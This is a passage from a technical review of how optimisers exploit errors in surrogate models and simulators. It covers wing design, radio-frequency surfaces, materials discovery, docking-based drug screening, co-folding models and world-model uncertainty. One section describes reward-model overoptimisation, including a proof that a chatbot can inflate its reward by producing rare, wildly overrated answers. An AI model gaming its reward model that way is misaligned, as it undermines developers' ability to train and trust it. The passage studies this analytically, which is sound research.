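Engineers get similar results with learned surrogates. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers on aerodynamic design tasks. Its surrogate for wing sections has an average drag error as low as 0.37% in ordinary airflow, but its prediction of lift divided by drag was about 9% off at the best design for that ratio. Part of the increase comes from dividing one prediction by another, and part from the search reaching the edge of the region where the surrogate is reliable. In a car-design task, every optimiser found cars with very low predicted drag but visibly unrealistic, drooping rears.

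Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, studied surfaces patterned with metal pixels that block or pass chosen radio frequencies. Even if the patterns must be symmetric, about 35 trillion are possible. The team trained a surrogate, a fast substitute for a physics solver, on 8,000 patterns. They then searched with a swarm of candidate patterns that moved towards the one with the lowest predicted mismatch so far. They ran this search 100 times for each of two targets, and in most runs for each target the surrogate predicted a mismatch below 0.05. When they checked the results with the slower physics solver, the mismatch was below 0.1 in only 10% of runs for one target and in none for the other.

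Many of the failures occurred because the candidates converged on a single pattern whose surrogate score was too high. When each candidate followed only its own best result, the success rates rose to 28% on the harder target and 99% on the easier one. Using the slow solver at every step removed surrogate error and raised the rates to 79% and 100%, but some searches still failed on the harder target.

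*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lets optimisers and AI agents design aircraft wings with 38 adjustable settings. A surrogate model estimates a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a detailed simulation of airflow, takes about 30 processor-core hours, and each search can run it 32 times. CFD sometimes fails to return a score, but the surrogate always returns one because it was trained only on cases where CFD had succeeded. The table shows how many of ten searches ended with a wing that CFD could score, for three versions of one optimiser.

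| How the search used CFD results | Low load | Nominal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| To choose among wings already found | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| To guide the search for new wings | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Reordering the designs the surrogate rated best did not help, because they tended to share the same faults. A failed CFD run does not prove that a wing is bad, though. With finer settings, the program that divides the surrounding air into cells succeeded on 605 of 1,913 shapes that had failed before. CFD is also a simulator, so these results measure only how far the surrogate departs from CFD.

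Surrogates do sometimes lead to the right optimum. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026), agents used a surrogate to study how a copper target deforms when a fast copper plate hits it. Full simulations confirmed the region they found with the surrogate. The surrogate was trained on 1,024 simulations of designs with only four settings, enough for a grid with more than five values per setting. No practical dataset could cover a wing's 38 settings that densely.

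### Reward models and predicted materials

People can't rate millions of chatbot answers, so developers optimise against a surrogate for human judgement called a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far this optimisation can go. They used one large reward model in place of people, trained smaller ones on its ratings, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones.

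Let d measure how far the optimised answers have moved from the original chatbot's (it is the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence). When the researchers kept the best of many sampled answers, the improvement according to the large model followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished by d = α/β, while the small model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more ratings raised the peak. In this experiment the "people" were also a model, which made it possible to measure the decline exactly but left out the inconsistency of human raters.

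Materials scientists screen crystals with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical calculation of energy. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, trained networks to predict its results, checked the most promising crystals with the full calculation and retrained on the outcomes. After several rounds, the calculation confirmed more than 80% of the structures the networks predicted to be stable, and the team listed about 380,000 new stable crystals. Repeated checking had largely corrected the networks' tendency to overestimate stability, but the calculation itself also has errors.

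Some of those errors showed up when a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, tried to make predicted materials. Its developers reported 41 successes among 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was a new material. The predictions had given every element its own place in the crystal, but elements often share places, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known, disordered ones. A search for crystals that look new will favour this mistake. Docking programs, which predict how well molecules bind to proteins, also produce false hits when chemists screen very large collections of molecules.

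### Solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in

Exploiting a simulator is sometimes acceptable. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, argue that reinforcement-learning researchers should distinguish solving a simulator from using it as a proxy for learning in deployment. Someone looking for a faster way to multiply matrices wants to solve the simulator itself, so any method that raises the score is fair, including running many copies at once or jumping back to an earlier state.

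A program that learns while running a water-treatment plant has only one plant and can't undo its mistakes. If researchers use a simulator to predict how well it will learn there, running several copies of the simulator or resetting it makes the result misleading. So does trying many settings and discarding the bad runs, because every one of those runs would have affected a real plant. Vandergrift and colleagues find that some well-known work leaves it unclear whether the simulator is a proxy for a real system. For example, Dreamer learns its own model of the game Minecraft when it could plan in the game directly, which suggests that the game is a proxy, but it trains on 64 copies at once, which a single real system wouldn't allow.

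They set aside a third use, in which somebody finds a solution in a detailed simulator and then applies it in the real world. Most design agents work this way. An agent like this can copy and reset the simulation freely, because only the final design leaves the simulator. But the design's score matters only to the extent that the simulator is right about that design, and a stronger optimiser will find more of the simulator's errors as well as more good designs.

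### Penalties and deliberate pessimism

One remedy is to subtract something from uncertain predictions before the search sees them. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, did this for programs that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't run new trials. They trained several models of the environment, derived an uncertainty u from them for each state and action, and replaced the predicted reward r with

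r − λu.

With an uncertainty weight of λ = 1, an action with a predicted reward of 14 and an uncertainty of 6 scores 8, so it ranks below an action with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, which scores 9. If the penalty is always at least as large as the overestimate that the model's error can cause, the penalised total is a lower limit on the reward the program will get in reality.

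*MOReL*, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), uses a hard cutoff instead. If any two models disagree about the next state by more than a threshold, the simulated run stops with a large penalty. The program learns to stay where the models agree, which also limits the errors that build up over many steps. However, it will miss a good route that passes briefly through unfamiliar states.

Both methods fail if the models agree on a wrong prediction, and both can reject good options. In one *WingBench* run, an agent trained its own group of models, which predicted a ratio of 22.9 for one wing. The supplied surrogate predicted 24.85. Partly because of this disagreement, the agent postponed testing that family of wings. When it later tested the wing, CFD gave 24.89.

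*Conservative Objective Models* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) builds the pessimism into the surrogate. During training, the method repeatedly searches the unfinished surrogate for designs it scores highly, then adjusts the surrogate to lower those scores while keeping the scores of known designs up. This removes many of the errors that the final search would otherwise select. The method needs no separate uncertainty estimate, but it takes extra computation, and someone has to choose how strong the adjustment should be. It also lowers the scores of new designs that really are good. Because the finished surrogate's scores are deliberately biased, an agent should not use them to decide whether a design meets a fixed requirement.

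### Staying near the data

An agent can also limit how far the search moves from tested designs. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) searches a surrogate and then uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual the best design is. This distance accounts for which settings tend to occur together, so it can flag an untested combination of individually ordinary values. The method converts the distance to a score between 0 and 1, accepts the design if the score is at most 0.6, and otherwise sends it to the full solver.

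A *WingBench* agent devised a softer version during its search. The surrogate had predicted 32.8 and 35.7 for its first two wings, and CFD gave 32.1 and 33.2. The agent then subtracted about 5 points from the surrogate's predictions for each unit of distance from the nearest wing in the original data. Its next wing reached 33.4, but the one after that was no better. Yang and colleagues point out that two observations are very little evidence for setting such a penalty.

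A distance limit excludes the truly new designs that may have been the reason for searching, and distance is only a rough guide to error. Gao and colleagues found that penalising the KL divergence during training did not measurably improve the large model's rating at a given distance, and that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that such a penalty can fail completely if a reward model makes rare, enormous errors, because a chatbot can raise its average score without limit by producing a few wildly overrated answers slightly more often. The reward models it examined did not seem to have such errors.

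### Scoring the winner again

The most direct remedy is to score the winner with a second simulator whose errors are unrelated to the first one's. For the winner of 1,000 designs in the earlier table, the second score would average 56.9, the true value, because the search did not select for the second simulator's errors. If the agent instead rescores the best 20 designs and picks the one with the highest second score, that score will also tend to be too high, though by less. The agent then needs a third score to estimate the chosen design's true value.

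Models with unrelated errors are as hard to find in design as in climate science. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) compared several design methods by rescoring their airfoils with nine independently trained surrogates, and all nine ranked the methods in the same order. This agreement is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on a quirk of one network, but weaker evidence that it did not depend on errors in the airflow simulations that the surrogates imitate.

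Rescoring only at the end can also leave an agent with no good design, as happened in many of the wing searches. Xue and colleagues therefore ran their slow solver during the search, on one pattern per round. In the early rounds they chose the patterns with the most uncertain predictions. Later, they moved the search towards patterns that the solver had confirmed, and returned to uncertain regions whenever the search stopped improving. This raised the success rate from under 10% to over 50%, using about a tenth of the computing that the slow solver alone would have needed.

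To find uncertain predictions, the researchers checked whether the surrogate's output obeyed a physical law that links the waves a surface reflects to the waves it transmits. The size of the violation tracked the surrogate's error about as well as disagreement among ten separately trained networks did, but required only one network. In earlier tests, rechecking the most uncertain 10% of predictions cut the largest error by 50 to 60%, while rechecking a random 10% made almost no difference.

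## What drug discovery learned by testing predicted molecules

Xue and colleagues checked their surrogate against a slower solver, which is still a simulator. Drug chemists can often order the molecules that a program ranks highly and measure whether they work. Research groups led by Brian Shoichet and John Irwin at the University of California, San Francisco have tested thousands of molecules, including many with mediocre or poor scores. Their results show how often molecules with a given score work when tested. Weather forecasters have similar records of predictions and outcomes, but few designers do.

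### How docking scores a molecule

Many drugs work by binding to a protein, usually in a pocket on its surface. Docking programs predict how well a molecule will fit the pocket. The program starts from the protein's three-dimensional structure, bends the molecule into hundreds of shapes and tries these in thousands of orientations. For each placement, it estimates an energy from the attraction between electric charges, the contact between surfaces and the energy needed to remove the water around the molecule. The lowest energy becomes the molecule's score, so a more negative score means a better predicted fit. This takes about a second per molecule, so 1,500 processor cores can dock 138 million molecules in little more than a day.

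Docking is this fast because it leaves a lot out. The protein usually stays rigid, and many scores ignore entropy, as *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* points out. (Entropy includes the freedom of movement that a molecule loses when it binds.) The scores use the same unit as real binding energies, kilocalories per mole, but their values are far too large. At room temperature, every 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes binding ten times stronger, and a strongly binding drug has an energy of about −12. Good candidates often have docking scores of −60, which would mean they bind about 10³⁵ times more strongly than that drug.

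Docking scores are more useful for comparing candidates, because the candidates share some of the error. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) analysed 506 molecules that chemists had docked and then tested against the σ₂ receptor, a protein in cell membranes. A good docking score is decent evidence that a molecule binds, since a randomly chosen binder had a better score than a randomly chosen non-binder 79% of the time. But the correlation between score and binding strength among the 201 binders was only 0.21, so the score is poor evidence of how strongly a molecule binds.

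### From a score to a probability

Most docking studies test only a few dozen top-scoring molecules, so they can't show how much the score matters. For the dopamine D4 receptor, a protein on nerve cells, the San Francisco groups instead chose molecules from 12 bands of scores, from excellent to very poor. A supplier made 549 of them to order, and 122 were hits, meaning that at a concentration of 10 micromolar they displaced more than half of a radioactive compound from the receptor.

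The hit rate was 22 to 26% in the best bands, fell steadily as the scores got worse, and reached zero at about −43. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to these results, which one can write as

h(s) = 24% / (1 + exp(0.28(s + 54))),

where s is the docking score. The rate levels off at 24% for the best scores and is half of that at −54. The values below follow from the formula.

| Docking score | Estimated hit rate | Expected hits in 50 tests |
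|---|---|---|
| −70 | 24% | 12 |
| −60 | 20% | 10 |
| −54 | 12% | 6 |
| −50 | 6% | 3 |
| −43 | 1% | 0 or 1 |

An agent can use this curve to convert a score of −60 into a 20% chance of a hit, much as a forecaster can use records of past floods to correct a simulated flood risk. Most bands contained only 35 to 40 molecules, so a measured hit rate of 24% could be off by 14 percentage points through chance alone. The curve is less affected by chance because it uses all 549 results, but its estimates are reliable only if the hit rate follows this shape.

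An agent that keeps optimising a molecule's score eventually gains little, because the chance of a hit levels off at the best scores. Improving a score from −50 to −60 more than triples the chance of a hit, but going from −60 to −70 adds only about four percentage points, and three out of four of the best-scoring molecules still fail.

The curve can also be used to estimate how many of the library's 138 million molecules are active, including those nobody has made. Multiplying the number of molecules at each score by the hit rate there, and adding up the results, gives about 453,000, with a 95% range from 188,000 to just over a million. This assumes that molecules with the same score are equally likely to bind, which isn't quite true, because chemists could see differences that the score missed. Among top-ranked molecules, those chemists picked by eye had about the same hit rate as those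 picked by score alone, but 44% of the hits picked by eye bound at less than 1 micromolar, compared with 27% of the hits picked by score.

### Each protein needs its own curve

An agent that applies one protein's curve to another can badly misjudge molecules. A score of −70 is excellent for the D4 receptor but would be poor for AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that destroys antibiotics. Among molecules tested against AmpC, the median score was −85.6 for those that worked and −82.8 even for those that didn't.

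Ranks are easier to compare than scores. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, use a measure called pProp:

pProp = −log₁₀(rank / library size).

A molecule at the edge of the best 1% has a pProp of 2, and one at the edge of the best 0.001% has a pProp of 5. In earlier screens of three proteins, the best place to pick molecules was at a pProp of around 5, or about rank 17,000 in a library of 1.7 billion. An agent could start there with a new protein, but it would still need to test molecules to learn the hit rate.

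Estimating a hit rate reliably requires testing many molecules. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC and tested 1,521, then compared the results with an earlier screen of 99 million molecules in which chemists had tested 44. The hit rate was 22.4% in the larger screen and 11.4% in the earlier one, according to medchemash in *Virtual screening. Validated*. But the earlier rate is based on only five hits, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 25%, so the apparent doubling could be mostly luck. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their own 1,521 results, the hit rate stabilized only with several hundred molecules.

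Mailhot and colleagues provide better evidence that larger libraries help. They searched 13.2 billion molecules with a program that docks only those resembling earlier high scorers. It found about 80% of the top-scoring molecules after docking 0.15% of the library. Of 187 molecules tested from this search, 27 inhibited AmpC at concentrations below 13 micromolar, compared with 11 of the 187 best-scoring molecules tested from the library of 1.7 billion. Hit rates also depend heavily on what counts as a hit, so an agent that reports a probability of success has to say which standard it means. Of the 241 molecules the team tested from the larger library, 44% worked by a lenient standard of 400 micromolar, but only 10% worked at less than 10 micromolar.

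### Artefacts at the top of the list

Searching more molecules can keep improving results despite the optimizer's curse, but it also turns up more of the rare molecules that score well only because of a fault in the program. When the San Francisco groups docked 1.3 billion molecules against the σ₂ receptor, more than 98 of the top 100 had a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. With the D4 receptor, the usual fault was that the program had bent molecules into shapes that would take too much energy to hold. Below the top 100,000, such artefacts almost disappeared.

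Artefacts fill more of the top ranks as the library grows. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact and every artefact outscores every real candidate. A library of a million molecules then contains 10 artefacts, so a chemist who tests the top 100 wastes a tenth of the tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, so all 100 tests are wasted. Artefacts are too rare to show up in the small trial runs that chemists use to check a docking program, and their causes differ from protein to protein, so fixing one doesn't prevent others.

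One remedy is to take some molecules from below the very top of the ranking. In simulations, the groups picked 20 molecules from each of five rank ranges, from the top 100 down to the top million. For large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It sacrifices little, because many thousands of molecules in a big library have scores on the flat part of the curve.

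Chemists can also rescore the best molecules with a method that has different faults. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) did this with FACTS, which treats the surrounding water differently from the docking program. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) gives the results. Among more than 1,400 AmpC candidates that chemists had already tested, FACTS flagged 268 whose two scores didn't fit the general pattern, and 262 of these had shown no activity. The researchers then applied the filter to 128 untested high-scoring molecules and had all of them made. None of the 39 flagged molecules worked at 200 micromolar, but 51 of the other 89 did. Testing only the unflagged molecules would have raised the hit rate from 40% to 57%.

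For three of the other proteins in the study, however, FACTS flagged one strong binder as a probable artefact. More computing doesn't necessarily make a filter better. GBMV, which needs more computing than FACTS, caught at most 24 of the 39 inactive molecules and wrongly flagged nine real binders. Another method that needs more computing, which calculates binding energies by gradually switching a molecule's interactions on and off, caught 37 and flagged no binders. An agent should therefore test a filter on molecules with known results before using it to reject new ones.

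### The applicability domain

Chemists also need to know which molecules a learned model's track record covers. They call this the model's applicability domain, the part of chemical space where they know how large its errors are. It corresponds to the validation domain in engineering.

Researchers often draw the boundary by similarity to the training data. The Tanimoto coefficient measures this similarity by dividing the number of structural features that two molecules share by the number found in either. If two molecules have 20 different features between them and share seven, the coefficient is 0.35. With one widely used set of features, randomly chosen pairs of molecules score about 0.25, and chemists usually regard a pair below 0.35 as having different core structures.

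People often test a learned model on a random part of the data they've set aside, but this makes the model look more accurate than it will be on new chemistry. Chemists tend to make molecules in series of close relatives. If a dataset contains 100 series of ten molecules and a model is trained on a random 80% of them, an average of about seven of each test molecule's nine relatives will be in the training set. The model can then do well by predicting values close to theirs. This tests how well the model fills gaps in known series, but an agent may want to use it on a series that doesn't exist yet. Researchers get a more realistic estimate by keeping whole series out of the training set, or by training on old results and testing on later ones.

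### Learned models of structure and strength

Co-folding models are the most prominent learned alternative to docking. They take a protein's sequence and the chemical structure of a ligand (a molecule that binds to the protein), and predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. Kim and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on Mac1, a coronavirus protein. They had measured how 551 ligands sit in its pocket but had not published the structures, so no model could have trained on them. On the 489 clearest structures, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their real position, a little more than the length of a chemical bond. Boltz-2 placed 53% that closely, and docking into a fixed protein structure placed 40%.

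Most of these ligands were unlike anything in the training data, and the models did about as well on them as on familiar ones. But the models had a familiar protein to work with, since public databases contained structures of up to 326 of the team's own molecules bound to Mac1 before the training cutoffs. The test therefore shows only that the models can place new ligands in a known pocket.

The models were much worse at predicting how the pocket changes. In 20 structures, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It still placed many ligands correctly, which suggests that it reproduces familiar arrangements more than it calculates physical forces. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers altered proteins so that bulky parts filled the binding site. Co-folding models still placed ligands there with high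 confidence. An agent could run this kind of test without a laboratory, by changing the input so that the correct prediction must change and distrusting the model if its output stays the same.

Runs N' Poses is a collection of 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the co-folding models' training cutoffs. According to *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), results on this collection show that the models largely memorise how ligands sit in their pockets. When a ligand could take up several arrangements, the co-folding model in that study also nearly always got the proportions wrong. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces another co-folding model, reports that both Pearl and Boltz-2 sometimes put ligands into the pocket most common in the training data instead of the right one. It also argues that an error limit of 2 ångströms is too generous, because many predictions within it miss contacts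 that matter for drug design.

It is less clear what makes a case unfamiliar. *MIRAGE* (2026) studied predictions of binding strength and found that accuracy rose with the training data's coverage of the protein's family, but not with the ligand's similarity to training ligands. If so, a test that holds back only unusual ligands would still be too easy. The finding seems to conflict with the evidence for memorised ligand positions, but the similarity measure used with Runs N' Poses accounts for where in the protein a ligand binds, while *MIRAGE* compared only the ligands' chemical features. Familiar pockets could explain both results, as well as the good performance on Mac1. Unfamiliar cases are scarce, however. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compared four models on the least familiar part of Runs N' Poses, where 83 structures had predictions from all four.

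### What a confidence score is about

Co-folding models also output a confidence score. On Mac1, AlphaFold 3's score indicated fairly well whether it had placed a ligand correctly. Kim and colleagues then checked whether the score could separate binders from non-binders among molecules that chemists had selected by docking and tested. The table gives the chance that a random binder scores higher than a random non-binder, so 50% is no better than guessing.

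| Protein | Molecules tested | Docking score | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 79% | 56% | 84% |
| AmpC | 1,293 | 77% | 61% | 68% |
| D4 receptor | 541 | 71% | 46% | 71% |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score was almost useless for predicting whether a molecule would bind. Its developers designed the score to judge a molecule's predicted position, so it can be high for a molecule that doesn't bind. An agent could easily mistake confidence in the position for confidence in binding. Boltz-2 predicts binding strength directly and did about as well as docking overall, although docking is roughly 10,000 times faster. Kim and colleagues caution that docking had an advantage on lists that docking had produced. I expect the effect to be mixed, since those lists also contain many of docking's worst mistakes.

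Boltz-2's raw predictions of binding strength also need correcting. For 202 Mac1 ligands, they correlated fairly well with the measured strengths (0.6) but were off by a factor of about 15 on average, mostly because Boltz-2 overestimated how strongly the ligands bind. Predicting the average strength for every ligand would have been off by a factor of about 5. After Kim and colleagues corrected the predictions with a straight line fitted to the measurements, the error fell to a factor of about 3.5. The size of the correction varied between proteins. Among molecules that did bind, it cut the average error from 1.81 to 0.42 kilocalories per mole for AmpC, but only from 0.70 to 0.54 for the σ₂ receptor. An agent can't use a line fitted to one protein to correct predictions for another, so it needs some measurements on each.

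Agreement between predictions can help too. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examined more than 13,000 sets of 25 positions, each generated by a model for a single ligand, and found that agreement within a set indicates accuracy. Agreement between different co-folding models is weaker evidence, because AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 made similar errors on Mac1 (correlation 0.72). AlphaFold 3's errors were less correlated with docking's (0.45), so docking is the more useful second opinion even though it was less accurate.

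### Blind challenges

Protein-structure prediction owes much of its reputation to CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures before anyone publishes them. Kim and colleagues point out that the field has no equally established contest for ligands. The closest is CACHE, in which teams choose molecules for a given protein and the organisers obtain and test them. Mahale (2026) lists CACHE's fourth challenge among the highlights of November 2026 in *This Week In Cheminformatics*.

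Small numbers of molecules make the rankings in such contests unreliable. Suppose one team's method has a true hit rate of 5%, another's has 10%, and each team submits 50 molecules. The worse method will find at least as many hits as the better one about 22% of the time. Contests to predict structures can use more cases. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes the release of 717 new structures with bound ligands for testing models that make such predictions.

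### When a failed test wastes one vial

Chemists could draw the D4 curve because a supplier delivered, within about six weeks, 93% of the molecules they ordered, and a laboratory could run the same test on all of them. A molecule that fails wastes one synthesis and a little laboratory time. That makes a 24% hit rate excellent at this stage, although a robot with the same success rate would be useless and possibly dangerous.

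Agents in other fields can still copy the most unusual part of the method by testing some candidates that the simulator rates as mediocre. Such tests could have shown how many good robots Nehme and colleagues' simulator wrongly rejected. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate, though. If an agent runs 20 tests and five succeed, the true success rate is probably between 9% and 49%.

Shared records can make up for some of this. According to medchemash, the San Francisco groups have put results for 11 proteins online, covering 6.3 billion docked molecules and 3,729 tested ones. Because the results include failures, an agent that has never used docking can check its reading of the scores against past tests before it orders any molecules.

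Even in drug discovery, cheap tests cover only the first stage. A hit binds to a protein in a laboratory dish, but a drug also has to reach that protein in a patient without doing harm elsewhere. Trials in people take years, so nobody can run 549 of them across a range of scores to see how the success rate changes with the score.

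## How a learned world model can estimate its own error

A docking program makes one prediction per molecule, and chemists can test several hundred of those predictions. A world model makes hundreds of predictions in a row, each based on the last. An agent may simulate thousands of these runs before it acts, so nobody can check every prediction against reality. Researchers therefore look for quantities an agent can compute during a run that tend to be high when the predictions are wrong.

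### How errors grow along a run

Suppose a simulator and the real system start in the same state and have at most a 1% chance of diverging at each step. The chance that they have diverged is then at most 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100.

The simulation lemma turns this into a limit on how wrong a simulator can be about a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Let the policy run for H steps and earn between 0 and 1 point at each step. V is its average total in reality, V̂ is its average total in the simulator, and ε is the largest chance of parting at any one step. Then

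|V − V̂| ≤ Σₜ₌₁ᴴ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≤ εH(H + 1)/2.

The two runs earn the same points until they diverge, and after that they can differ by at most one point per step. With ε at 1%, the sum is 0.53 points out of 10 for a 10-step run and 37 out of 100 for a 100-step run. A run ten times as long can therefore have an error about 70 times as large.

Formally, ε is the total variation distance between the real and simulated probabilities of each next state, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. The lemma assumes that ε holds in every state the policy reaches and that the simulator awards points correctly. It describes the worst case, and many errors in practice do less harm because the real and simulated runs later reach the same states or earn the same points anyway.

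A robot's simulated joint angles never match the real ones exactly, so researchers measure how far apart they are. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a world model for a four-legged robot and trained one version to predict from recorded states and another to continue from its own predictions, as the model does in use. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the first version had 5.9 times the error of the second on recordings that neither had seen. Yet the first was slightly more accurate over a single step on short stretches of data. An agent that chose between them by one-step accuracy would pick the less accurate model for a long plan.

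### Disagreement in an ensemble

The most common way to estimate ε, or something like it, is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights. The agent gives all of them the same state and action and measures how much their predictions differ. The networks make similar predictions where training data are plentiful and tend to make different ones where data are scarce.

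Each network can also predict a variance for the randomness in the system itself. *WIMLE* (2026) combines the two sources of uncertainty with a standard formula:

total variance = variance of the networks' mean predictions + mean of the networks' own variances.

The variance between the networks' predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce, and the average of the networks' own variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. If three networks predict that a robot will stop after 10, 12 and 14 centimetres, and each gives a variance of 1, the variance between the predictions is 2.7 and the total is 3.7.

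Some methods, such as MOPO, subtract disagreement from the predicted reward, and others use it to decide how long to simulate. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trains five prediction heads, each on its own random sample of the recordings, and stops a run when their disagreement passes a fixed threshold. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) instead measures the spread among repeated samples from a single model. It stops a run after ten steps, or sooner if the spread exceeds the 90th percentile for training cases.

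A fixed threshold works only if a given amount of disagreement indicates the same amount of error at every step. Singh tested this on RWM-U, a published robot world model that uses the disagreement among its five members as a penalty. The disagreement ranked errors very well, with a correlation of 0.90 with the actual error over runs of 100 steps, and it predicted error better than the step count did.

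The spread was far too small, though, as an estimate of the error's size. If it were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, 68% of errors would fall within it. Only 16% did after one step, and 4.6% after 100. To cover 68% of errors, Singh would have needed to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368, so no single correction factor would work. An agent could use this model's disagreement to pick the more predictable of two routes, but not to judge whether the robot will stay 5 centimetres from an edge.

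### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Disagreement between ensemble members can only reveal errors that they don't share. Suppose five networks trained on recordings from dry floors all underestimate a robot's stopping distance on a wet floor by about 10 centimetres. If their predictions differ by only about 1 centimetre, that spread greatly understates the error. Adding more networks would measure the spread more precisely but would not reveal the shared error. Related climate models have the same weakness, and networks that share all their data and design are even more closely related.

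The members of RWM-U share even more. They are five small heads on one large network, and 89% of each member's parameters are shared by all five. If the shared part does not detect that a foot is slipping, none of the heads can account for the slip.

The released program also averages the five members' predictions after each step and starts every member's next step from that average. Their spread at step 100 therefore reflects only one step of disagreement. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within the spread at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. On recordings withheld from training, fully separate networks reached 48% and members with a shared part reached 42%, both well short of 68%.

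Singh also found a mistake in how RWM-U's members learn to predict the system's randomness. During training, the program draws a random sample from a member's predicted distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and penalises its squared distance from the real outcome y. On average this penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ².

Any σ above zero makes the penalty larger, so training pushes σ towards zero however random the system is. RWM-U's developers had taken the low values as a sign that the environment had almost no randomness. On artificial data with known noise, the same kind of network learned the right noise level once Singh trained it with a standard likelihood penalty. An agent with access to the training code could find such a mistake without running the robot.

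These measurements come from one robot with one gait, and Singh didn't train a policy in the model. They show that the penalty is the wrong size, but not how much worse a robot would walk because of it.

### Training the uncertainty to grow

In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) train a model to become less certain the further ahead it predicts. They start with videos that have no record of actions, so many futures are possible from the same frame. Their ensemble predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and an added training penalty encourages its variance to grow with the distance. After further training on control tasks, the model outperformed earlier ones on three sets of simulated robot benchmarks.

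This addresses the problem of a spread that stays small while errors accumulate. But better control doesn't show that the variance is the right size, and uncertainty doesn't always grow with time. If you drop a marble into a bowl, its position after half a second is hard to predict, but after a minute it will be at the bottom. A model that has learned to be less certain about later times could overestimate its error at one minute and underestimate it at half a second.

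*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) uses proper scoring rules to train a video model to output a confidence estimate for each part of the image, so the uncertainty can depend on the content of the scene. These estimates were calibrated within the range of the training data. Outside that range, they could still help flag unfamiliar scenes, which is a weaker claim than giving the right probability of error.

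### Predicting hallucinated runs

A world model hallucinates when it generates a plausible-looking future that the real system would not produce. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model on 200 simulated control tasks and distinguished three kinds of hallucination. For each kind, they devised a warning signal that an agent can compute without knowing what the real system would do.

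| Fault | Example | Warning signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the scene | An unfamiliar maze appears with the walls of a maze from the training data | Turn the predicted state into an image, encode the image again, and measure how much the state has changed |
| The model ignores the action | The predictions hardly get worse when researchers shuffle the actions | Measure how much the prediction still moves during the last steps of generating it |
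| The scene departs from the rules | In the game Pong, the ball jumps back into play after a point | Generate the next state from several random seeds and measure the spread |

Fast scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the usual amount of motion in the task. They then compared the signals with the measured quality of about 9,000 simulated sequences that they had kept out of training. Each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 with poor quality. They reasonably see the agreement between the signals as evidence that the signals are real, but all three come from the same model, so they could miss the same errors. The sequences also came from tasks in the training data, where an agent needs warnings least.

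*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network as the detector, trained only on real transitions. The network estimates how far a predicted state would have to move to become a plausible successor of the current one. A larger distance makes the prediction more suspect. A randomly chosen bad prediction had a larger estimated distance than a randomly chosen good one 80% of the time in one navigation task and 69% of the time in another.

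The detector doesn't use the action, so it can flag a simulated agent that walks through a wall, but not one that turns left after a command to turn right, because both turns are possible. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to catch this second kind of error with a network that infers the action from the predicted movement, but its results were no better than chance. The world model had used the action to make its prediction, so even its bad predictions were consistent with that action. Errors that look plausible are the hardest to detect and probably also the most likely to mislead a planner.

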